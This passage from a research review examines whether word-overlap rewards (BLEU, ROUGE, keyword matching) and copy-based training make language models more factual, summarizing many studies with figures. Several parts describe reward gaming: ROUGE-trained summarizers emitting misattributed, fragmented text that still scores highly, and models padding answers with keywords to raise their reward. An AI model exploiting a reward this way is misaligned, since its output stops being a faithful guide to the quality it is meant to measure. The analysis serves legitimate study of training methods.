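| A connection is left hanging, as when a summary opens with "But" | 10.7% |
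| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

How damaging these problems are depends on what counts as unfaithful. Only the first and third make a summary state something the article doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. The others confuse readers or give them a skewed impression. Earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found unsupported content in roughly 30% of reworded summaries of the same kind of article, and errors of all kinds in 42%. Copying was therefore much safer than the rewording of that period, though not completely safe.

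The rate of problems also depended on how a system chose its text. Taking the first three sentences caused the fewest problems, because they were written to be read together. Two programs that chose sentences or fragments to maximize ROUGE against the reference summary caused the most, and they often chose text from the middle of the article. An overlap reward can therefore give its highest score to one of the most misleading extracts.

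A support reward would probably also miss these errors. A checker that judges one sentence at a time will accept each copied sentence, because the mistake is in how the sentences fit together. Zhang and colleagues tested four automatic measures of faithfulness, and three had little or no correlation with the annotators' overall judgements.

The linked answers in the prompting experiment show a similar weakness. Long and colleagues had a language model judge which answers joined unrelated parts of a passage into an unsupported conclusion. With Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, the linked answers were rated worst on all three collections, below even the ordinary answers. Apparently, a few transition words were enough to connect things that were separate in the source.

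A system can also quote accurately and still fail to answer the question. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a search tool for more than 100,000 research papers that replies only with passages copied from them. They call it "hallucination-free" because it invents no words, but it still has to select what to quote. The researchers took 100 pairs of a query and a retrieved passage, marked by hand which words, if any, were relevant, and tested several models on them. About 65% of the words the best model quoted were marked as relevant, and it quoted only 45% of all the relevant words.

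Some models quoted when they should have returned nothing. Of the 100 passages, 53 were irrelevant, but one version of Mistral Small left only 35 unquoted. One query asked how many training examples remained after a hate-speech dataset was reduced. A retrieved passage gave many figures about such a dataset but none about a reduction, and four of the systems still quoted from it. A reader could easily mistake one of those figures for the answer.

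The test had only 20 queries, and Recski and colleagues found it hard to decide what deserved quoting, so some of the measured error is disagreement about relevance. Even so, a quotation proves only that the source contains those words. The reader still has to trust that those words answer the question and that the quotation doesn't omit anything important nearby.

### When the passage is false

An answer that is faithful to its source will repeat the source's errors, as the benchmarks that favour copying clearly show. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) took school science questions and used a language model to write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly with no passage. When given the false passages, it chose the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. That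 is a poor result by the benchmark's standard, but many users would be glad to have a model that rejected such false claims.

For the 241 FaithEval questions used to train CopyPasteLLM, the answer labelled correct was false. Training therefore rewarded the model, on about two thirds of the questions, for reaching a false conclusion because a passage supported it.

Supporters of this kind of training can reasonably argue that testing whether a model relies on its source requires false passages, because when the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Ming and colleagues also told the models to use only the information in the passage, so the task was to report what the passage supported. Outside a benchmark, the document is often right and the model's memory out of date, as when a law or a dosage guideline has changed since training.

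Another reply is that such training needn't damage what a model knows. Si and colleagues' trained models answered the school science questions about as well as before when given no passage. False passages also helped in training, since average accuracy on short-answer tasks fell from 73.1% to 67.8% when the researchers trained with true ones instead. CopyPasteLLM improved on ConFiQA's unaltered passages as well as its false ones.

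These replies show that a model can learn to follow a passage and still retain the facts, but not that it would warn a user when the two conflict. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, studied this in medicine, the field that Long and colleagues have most in mind. They took questions comparing treatments, along with the clinical trials that answered them, and replaced the treatments with substitutes ranging from unknown words to toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caution. Perhaps models reject false school science because they have learned the subject so well, but accept anything that looks like a clinical trial. Whatever the reason, it is hard to argue that models used in medicine need more training in deference alone.

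Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, found that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they are given. A developer may therefore have to decide whether factual accuracy or faithfulness to that text matters more for a particular product.

Quoting a source partly protects an answer from the source's errors. "The guidebook gives the height as 8,489 metres" is true even though the guidebook is wrong, and the reader knows where to check the figure. An answer loses this protection when the model states the figure as its own conclusion without naming the source, which is closer to what stamping teaches. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce errors and bias in the source, and recommend human oversight in sensitive uses.

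It is also unclear how much the benchmark gains would matter in practice. *CUB* (2025) compared seven techniques for making models use their passages better, and many looked more effective on simple artificial datasets than on realistic ones. CopyPasteLLM was not among the seven, but its results fit the pattern. On PubMedQA, which uses real biomedical abstracts, training raised accuracy from 88.6% to 91.4% with Mistral-7B and from 97.3% to 97.5% with Llama-3-8B. Those starting scores left less room to improve, particularly for Llama.

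### Where the view is strongest

The PubMedQA results also give a good indication of when copying helps. In one part of the dataset, experts had either agreed on the answer from the start or disagreed and had to negotiate. Long and colleagues take early agreement as a sign that the abstract was clear. On those questions, CopyPasteLLM's accuracy with Llama-3-8B was 86.9%, compared with 75.5% for the untrained model told to rely on the passage. On the negotiated questions, the figures were 51.3% and 48.9%, and with Llama-3.1-8B, CopyPasteLLM scored slightly below the untrained model. The researchers attribute the weaker results to ambiguous abstracts, which may contain no sentence that settles the question and so nothing suitable to copy.

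Quotation therefore makes most sense when someone has already vetted the source, the answer is in one place, and the user wants to know what the document states. Examples include looking up a notice period in a contract or a maximum dose on a drug label. Even then, the system should quote enough surrounding text to keep the meaning intact, because the dose on the label may be for adults only.

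## The view that matching a good reference answer improves factuality without copying

Many requests, such as "What was the world population in 2000?" or "Write a polite reply to a wedding invitation", come without a document, so the model has to answer from memory. Supporters of overlap rewards argue that comparing these answers with strong reference answers teaches the model to get names, numbers and formatting right, and that the model has no document to copy from.

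### How word overlap can reward accuracy

The argument depends on keeping the reference answer hidden, so that a model can't score well by repeating it. Pham and colleagues found that when the prompt contains passages, a support reward rewards copying them. A reward for overlap with any visible text has the same weakness. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) points out that if the reward were overlap with the user's instruction, a response could get a perfect score by repeating the instruction.

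Some of the wording an answer can share with its reference is factual. Chang and colleagues describe a user who asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference answer gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. The response the user preferred, which labelled its languages and included the figure 6.1, had a BLEU score of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other response.

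BLEU gives a fact no more weight than any other word, though. Suppose a 100-word answer matches its reference exactly except for a wrong year in the middle. The error affects one of the 100 single words, two of the 99 two-word sequences, three of the 98 three-word sequences and four of the 97 four-word sequences. The score falls from 1 to about 0.97. Writing "large" where the reference has "big" would lower the score just as much.

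Across many prompts, an overlap reward can still favour accuracy, because good writers vary their wording more than their facts. Five people describing the first Moon landing will choose different verbs, but they should all give the year as 1969. A model therefore gains more reliably from giving the right year than from guessing the reference's verb. This works only if the model already gives the right year some of the time, since training reinforces answers the model itself has produced.

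### BLEU as a judge of answers

Chang and colleagues first tested whether BLEU could pick the answers people prefer. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and left out ties. Language models wrote the reference answers. The table shows how often each method chose the same answer as the user.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
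| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

BLEU with five references came within four points of a larger reward model, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on large numbers of human judgements. This holds for both figures the paper gives for that model, 75.6% and 77.6%. Combining BLEU (with one reference from Claude) and a reward model did better than either alone, which suggests that they measure different qualities.

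The strength of the reference mattered. With references from the weakest model, BLEU did worse than simply choosing the longer answer. Agreement also tended to fall as the difference in length between the reference and the answers being compared grew. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that a long text contains so many unmatched word sequences that they obscure the useful matches. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different.

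These results mostly concern answers written without a source text. When the researchers sorted about 18,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons by task, only about 5% involved summarizing, editing or answering questions about a document.

### BLEU as a training reward

They then used BLEU to train three models, a method they call BLEUBERI. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they took the 5,000 on which a model's first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. GRPO compared eight answers to each prompt, rewarding each answer by its BLEU score against one reference.

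For comparison, they also trained the same models with the smaller reward model and by supervised training on the reference answers. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The Llama model couldn't follow chat prompts at first, so its starting version had already received supervised training on the whole pool.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
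|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models, with results fairly close to those from the reward model. BLEU can score an answer up to 48 times faster than the reward model, though other steps take up most of the training time. Random rewards produced no meaningful gain, so the improvement didn't come from GRPO alone.

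The comparison with supervised training is less favourable to BLEU. GRPO took 1,250 training steps, far more than one supervised pass over the same prompts. When the researchers ran supervised training for the same number of steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and almost tied with it on Llama. Good reference answers helped, but on these benchmarks rewarding a model for overlap with them worked no better than training it to imitate them.

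A further experiment varied the references, using Qwen2.5-7B and only 1,000 hard prompts.

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, partly written by people | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Using more references didn't beat the best single set, and references from a small Llama model worked slightly better than those from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. Gemini's references barely improved on the untrained model's 34.3. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so length is again a likely reason. A good reference seems to be one that is correct and that the model could plausibly match.

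### Whether the answers became more factual

Chang and colleagues tested factuality with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into checkable claims, searches the web for each one and asks a model whether the results support it. For each answer it calculates

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

where K is the median number of claims in answers to that set of questions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Precision is the better guide to hallucination, because a model can raise its recall just by writing more. These are the precision figures for Qwen2.5-7B.

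| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, short factual questions | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| LongFact, requests for detailed answers | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians, history questions from Reddit | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets. It also had the best combined score on LongFact and AskHistorians, and practically tied with the reward model on FreshQA (60.5 against 60.7).

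This is the most direct evidence that an overlap reward can improve factuality, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model. It shows that training with BLEU left fewer unsupported claims than other kinds of training did, but not that it reduced them from the untrained model's level. The comparison also includes only one supervised model, apparently the one trained for a single pass, and the margin on AskHistorians is one point over 100 questions.

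The checker makes mistakes. In one answer about Kane Tanaka, a Japanese woman known for her age, it accepted the claim that she "lived through" the Great Depression but rejected the claim that she "has lived through" it. The example also shows a limit of the reward, because training on other prompts did not supply a birth date that the model didn't know. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, all three trained models named Tanaka, but each gave a different wrong birth date and wrote as though she were still alive in 2023.

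Two of the researchers also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied 67.5% of the time, the other 52.5%. The two agreed only moderately when both had a clear preference. The comparison suggests similar overall quality, but it didn't measure accuracy separately.

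### Rewarding the words that carry the content

BLEU gives a date no more weight than any other word, so an obvious improvement is to reward only the words that matter. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, using reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR).

Before training, a language model reads each question and lists the key points that an answer should cover. For each point, it then picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference answer. Together the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds the keywords in the model's answer and compares their order with the order in the reference:

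score for a key point = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other keywords come in between. The content reward is the average score over all key points. Dividing by the length of the longer list penalizes a model for repeating keywords.

In an invented example, a user asks who first walked on the Moon and when. The reference answer is "On 20 July 1969, Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, followed by Aldrin." Its two key points are the date, with the keywords "20 July" and "1969", and the people, with the keywords "Armstrong" and "Aldrin".

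| Answer | Date | People | Content reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Armstrong and then Aldrin walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Armstrong and then Aldrin walked on the Moon on July 20, 1969." | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Aldrin and then Armstrong walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "Armstrong and Aldrin did not walk on the Moon on 20 July 1969." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula penalizes the wrong order, but it penalizes a different date format just as much and doesn't penalize the denial at all. Jiang and colleagues reduce the formatting problem by using three references per prompt and keeping the best score for each key point. That doesn't help with the denial, because keyword matching doesn't account for the meaning of the sentence around the keywords.

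A second reward covers style. For each prompt, the language model writes three to six short programs that check features such as length, headings or bullet points against the reference, and assigns each program a weight. The style reward is the total weight of the checks that an answer passes, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

The researchers trained models on 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. RLVRR raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score on five open-ended benchmarks from 11.6 to 39.8. Supervised training on the same prompts reached 36.3, a reward model 37.3 and BLEU 31.6. Supervised training on ten times as many examples reached 38.5, still slightly below RLVRR. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLVRR scored 31.1 using references from GPT-4o-mini and 28.9 using weaker ones from Llama3-70B-Instruct, but even the lower score was slightly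 above that of the larger supervised run.

Tests on the same 3-billion-parameter model show which parts of the reward mattered:

- With one reference instead of three, the score slipped from 31.1 to 30.7.
- Without the style reward, it was 28.3.
- With randomly chosen keywords, it was 27.0.
- With a simple count of how many keywords appeared, it collapsed to 17.8, because the model padded its answers to include as many as possible.

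The third result fits poorly with the theory behind the method, because even random keywords beat BLEU, which scored 23.8 on this model. Much of RLVRR's lead must therefore come from something other than finding the important words, perhaps from the style checks.

None of these benchmarks measures hallucination directly. The closest is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 74.2 to 75.7 with RLVRR and to 74.6 with BLEU. RLVRR has a plausible way of rewarding correct facts, but there is little evidence so far that it makes answers more factual.

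### Why the studies differ on BLEU

On Qwen2.5-7B, Chang and colleagues found that training with BLEU as the reward worked almost as well as training with a reward model, and better than a single supervised pass. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, training with BLEU scored nearly six points lower than training with the reward model and almost five lower than supervised training.

The choice of prompts is probably part of the explanation. BLEUBERI selects the prompts on which the starting model scores worst, while Jiang and colleagues sampled theirs at random. In a test by Chang and colleagues with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 with hard prompts and 40.7 with random ones.

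Long references may also have weakened BLEU. Chang and colleagues excluded reference answers longer than 512 tokens, while the extra references that Jiang and colleagues generated averaged about 650 tokens. The same model wrote Jiang and colleagues' original references. The two groups also used different benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues trained with BLEU at half the learning rate.

The two studies disagree less about supervised training than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues' supervised training made three passes over the data, so the fairer comparison is with the 1,250-step version in the other study, which also beat BLEU on the Qwen models. Both studies found that training with BLEU is much better than no training. Neither gives much reason to prefer it to well-run supervised training on the same references, except for the factuality results, which Jiang and colleagues didn't try to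 reproduce. Their one printed example goes against those results. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the BLEU-trained model said no, while the supervised and RLVRR models correctly said it had become Meta.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

Another way to avoid rewarding incidental wording is to have a model do the comparison. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, PrefBERT, on 19,000 examples of answers rated from 1 to 5 for quality against a reference. PrefBERT reads a reference and a new answer and predicts the rating, which becomes the reward.

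They compared it with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest common subsequence of all the words, and with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that synonyms can match. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers rated at least 4 out of 5, first by GPT-4 on the full test set and then by four of the researchers on 150 prompts.

| Training | GPT-4 | Researchers |
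|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| Supervised | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% |

GPT-4 and the researchers both rated answers from the model trained with PrefBERT favorably. GPT-4 also liked the answers from the model trained with the reward model, but the researchers found them far too long, at 710 words on average. The researchers thought training with ROUGE-L improved answers slightly, while GPT-4 judged that it made them worse. The ROUGE-L model's answers tended to be generic and repetitive. When asked to categorize several AI technologies, the model defined each one instead.

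These references were weaker than those in the BLEU and RLVRR studies. Some came from Reddit users and others from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. Imitating them worked very badly, but PrefBERT still got a useful signal from them, possibly because it had learned from ratings what a good answer looks like. It may also have learned to score formatted answers higher, since the share of answers with Markdown, such as headings and lists, rose from 29% to 81%.

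A larger model can use a reference more flexibly. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate references from DeepSeek-V3. The model then wrote five answers to each prompt and judged them in pairs with access to the reference, and the researchers used DPO to train it on the best and worst answers. The figures below are Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rates against GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks.

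| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then DPO, ranked by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Then DPO, ranked by a judge without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then DPO, ranked by a judge with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |

Rewarding word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE, improved somewhat on imitation. But a judge that never saw the reference did better than ROUGE, and showing it the reference added only about five points. Most of the gain over imitation on AlpacaEval therefore came from the model's own judgement.

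When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, the final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, while the Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Most of the AlpacaEval drop had already appeared after the imitation stage, when the model scored 28.7. Weak references do more harm when a model is trained to imitate them than when they are used to help judge its answers.

References help weak judges most. In a separate test on human preference data, a GPT-4o reference raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Accuracy across 11 models was 79.1% when they were asked which answer better followed the instruction, with the reference as a guide, and 77.7% when they were asked which answer was more similar to the reference.

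*Compute as Teacher* (2025) moves further from the original wording. It turns a model-written reference into a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "recommends lifestyle modifications", and rewards an answer according to the share it meets. An answer can meet a criterion in any wording, and a competent judge should detect when it mentions something only to deny it, which a keyword match would miss.

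### Whether the models copy the reference answers

A model can't copy from a source text if it isn't given one, but it can still learn the phrasing and preferences of whoever wrote the references, and an overlap reward reinforces both.

Chang and colleagues didn't measure how much reference phrasing their models reproduced. Their closest measure was a count of opening words. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The model evidently didn't learn this opening from the references, but the count covers only the first word or so of each answer.

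Jiang and colleagues compared outputs with references only for RLVRR and supervised training, not for the BLEU-trained model. On the training prompts, the supervised model's answers shared more wording with the references than RLVRR's did. On new prompts, they shared the same amount or less, which suggests that the supervised model had partly memorized its training answers. RLVRR showed no such drop. This is good evidence against memorization in RLVRR, but it doesn't show how far either model had picked up GPT-4o-mini's general style.

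The other worry is that models will stop giving valid alternatives. If a user asks for a good book for a ten-year-old and the reference recommends *Charlotte's Web*, an answer recommending *Matilda* will usually score lower, though it is just as good. Chang and colleagues checked for harm to creative writing using the creative tasks in one benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model. Training with BLEU scored about three points lower on the smaller Qwen model and three points higher on Llama. But the benchmark grades only one answer per prompt, so a model that always recommended *Charlotte's Web* could still score well.

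Jiang and colleagues tested variety more directly by sampling five answers to each prompt and measuring their overlap with Self-BLEU, where lower scores mean more varied wording. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and the official chat version of the same Qwen model 23.7. RLVRR's answers were therefore about as varied as those from ordinary methods, but these figures don't support the paper's claim that it increases diversity relative to other rewards. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so five differently phrased recommendations of *Charlotte's Web* would count as diverse. Nobody in either study checked whether the models still recommended *Matilda*.

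## What happens when the reference answer is itself flawed

An overlap reward can reduce fabrication only if the references contain only facts that the model can find in its source text or recall. Many reference datasets don't meet that condition.

### Two collections of news summaries

The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are article highlights, which Roit and colleagues describe as mostly copied from article sentences. That may overstate the copying, since Stiennon and colleagues found that only 36.8% of the highlights' two-word sequences matched the article in order.

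Even so, copying from the article scores well against these references. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, report that an article's first three sentences averaged 39.2 out of 100 on a version of ROUGE-1 that combines recall with precision. Their network, after training to imitate the highlights, scored 38.3. On this collection, an overlap reward should discourage fabrication, but mainly by encouraging models to copy from the article.

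Some of the highlights are flawed too. In 20 of 143 comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the article's first three sentences at least three points above the highlights on a seven-point scale. The researchers examined those 20 and found that 10 of the highlights contained information missing from the article. The highlights also commonly left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline. These were the worst cases, so the error rate across the whole collection is probably much lower.

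The problem is deeper in XSum, where the reference is each story's opening sentence and the source is the rest of the story. Journalists often put a date, a first name or a job title in the opening sentence and don't repeat it, so the reference contains facts that the source lacks.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the references for 500 articles. They found unsupported content in 76.9% of the references, counting only words that all three annotators had marked. Most of this content was information from outside the article, which appeared in 73.1% of the references. Roit and colleagues later asked raters to judge 100 XSum references and reject any that departed even slightly from the article. The raters judged 23.6% to be fully supported, almost the same as the 23.1% in the earlier study.

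Maynez and colleagues assumed without checking that the references were true. This was reasonable, because the journalists who wrote them knew the story. But a model that learns to add details as the journalists did doesn't have their knowledge, and most of the details the models added in that study were false.

### When a perfect score requires a fabrication

The reference summary for the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination includes the year 2016, which the article doesn't support, so no summary that uses only information from the article can match the reference perfectly.

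Lower ROUGE-1 scores didn't track accuracy closely either. One system's summary scored 45.7 despite saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets his party, his first name and the result wrong. Another scored 42.4; it included the correct year but described a "Zac Goldwin" seeking to become Labour's candidate. The highest-scoring summary, at 66.7, was accurate, however.

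Suppose the news story in the bridge example had opened with "A bridge built in 1890 is shut until spring", and this sentence became the reference, while the source text still didn't give the bridge's age. The table shows how training would reward three outputs, scored by one-word ROUGE recall and treated as one GRPO group.

| Output | Faithful to the source | Overlap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
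| "A bridge is shut until spring." | Yes | 0.67 | −1.34 |
| "A bridge built in 1850 is shut until spring." | No | 0.89 | +0.27 |
| "A bridge built in 1890 is shut until spring." | No | 1.00 | +1.07 |

The only faithful output gets the lowest score. Even an output with the wrong year scores higher than one with no year, because it matches the words "built" and "in". Combining recall with precision changes the first score to 0.80 but does not change the ranking. If many references had this form, a model would learn to give a construction date for every bridge, and it would usually have to invent one.

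This prediction is based on the formula, since neither Maynez and colleagues nor Roit and colleagues trained a model on XSum with an overlap reward, but their other results offer some indirect support. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, depending on the version, compared with 0.43 for an automatic check against the source. When they used that check to choose among four systems' summaries, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Roit and colleagues' support reward also lowered ROUGE while making summaries more faithful.

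Matching the reference and staying faithful to the source don't always conflict, though. In Maynez and colleagues' study, the system with the highest ROUGE scores also produced the most faithful summaries, so a better model can improve on both.

### What training on ROUGE did

Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE as a reward on CNN/Daily Mail. Their network, which had a mechanism for copying source words, first learned to imitate the highlights. For each article, it then wrote one summary by random sampling and another by choosing the most probable words. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower.

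Five people then rated summaries of each of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward raised the ROUGE score but made the summaries much harder to read. Paulus and colleagues print one about the racing driver Jenson Button, who had failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. It opens by copying the article almost word for word. It then has Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg, although in both the article and the reference that was Lewis Hamilton, and breaks down into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained network's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

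Flawed references don't explain this failure. ROUGE gave credit for words such as "finished ahead of" and "Rosberg" regardless of the sentence's subject, and the stray fragments lowered the score only slightly. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward instead produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Combining the reward with continued imitation restored readability but may not have restored accuracy. The combined model's summary of the same article was more fluent, but it called Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The raters weren't asked about accuracy, so it's unclear how typical such errors were.

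Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human preferences. They had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score, rather than training the model on each metric. Labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the references. As the number of candidates grew, summaries chosen using ROUGE peaked in quality earlier, and at a much lower level, than those chosen using the reward models.

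ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when both summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of those later comparisons.

Rewarding overlap with a reference probably limits how good a model's summaries can get, because the reference itself gets the highest possible score. The references here were Reddit users' own summaries of their posts, and labelers preferred summaries from the smaller feedback-trained model 61% of the time. With stronger models and better references, BLEU training has since produced much better results than these early experiments with ROUGE.

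### True facts that the model doesn't know

A reference can be entirely true and still teach a model to make things up. For example, if a reference biography includes a birthplace the model has never learned, the model can match it only by guessing.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S model. They asked each question many times with varied prompts and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained the model to imitate reference answers, varying the proportion of unknown facts but not the number of examples.

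The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. With training data made up entirely of unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of its best-known questions correctly when the researchers stopped training early. After 50 passes through the data, that figure was 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple equation fitted the results well:

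accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning an unknown fact therefore cost slightly more accuracy than learning a known one gained.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two Qwen models and one Llama model. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

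The earlier study suggested that models learn a habit of giving answers they have no basis for, but the newer study, by Kaplan and colleagues, revises this explanation. They compared it with the possibility that new facts interfere with what a model has stored about similar things. They taught a model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

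The realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while the codes lowered it by only 2.1. With a million invented facts, the names lowered it by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. A habit of guessing should have done equal damage in both cases, because both kinds of place were equally unfamiliar. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

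Interference convincingly explains why models forget facts they used to know. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before training, so their results don't rule out that models also learn to guess about things they never knew.

All these experiments used imitation, and an overlap reward would probably have a different effect. Imitation pushes a model towards the exact fact in the reference, even if the model would never have produced it. A reward reinforces only what the model writes itself, so new facts should cause less interference. The model still has an incentive to guess, because "She was born in Leeds" shares four words with "She was born in York", and an answer that omits the birthplace shares none of them.

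Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting by penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, much as a KL penalty does. This cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Such a penalty protects existing knowledge, but an overlap reward still gives credit for a guess.

### Removing or rewriting bad references

The obvious fix is to discard references that the source text doesn't support. Roit and colleagues tried this on XSum. They used an automatic checker to filter the training examples, then trained a model to imitate the references in the 60% that remained. The share of summaries that the checker rated as supported rose from 63.9% to 74.5%. The share that human raters judged supported rose only from 27.3% to 31.3%, which is within the margin of error.

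The checker was probably too lenient. If about 24% of the references were fully supported and the checker kept all of them, they would still make up only about 40% of the remaining examples. Filtering barely changed coverage (from 68.9% to 69.2%), so the small gain didn't come from more copying.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites work with better results, in which removing examples that were unfaithful to retrieved passages made models more faithful. The paper's own study covers questions that come without a source text, where the aim is to match the references to what the model knows.

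Their main method edits out facts the model doesn't know, since discarding a whole reference over one such fact would be wasteful. A language model splits the reference into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The model to be trained answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The language model then rewrites the reference without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

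Becker and colleagues compared this with other ways of preparing about 3,500 reference answers for Qwen3-4B. They tested the trained models on descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects from the WildHalu benchmark, and on 500 biographies. The first two columns of figures show the share of claims that a fact-checking program found supported.

| Reference answers | WildHalu | Biographies | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
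|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the model itself | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Written by the model, then fact-checked | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original, minus low-probability claims | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
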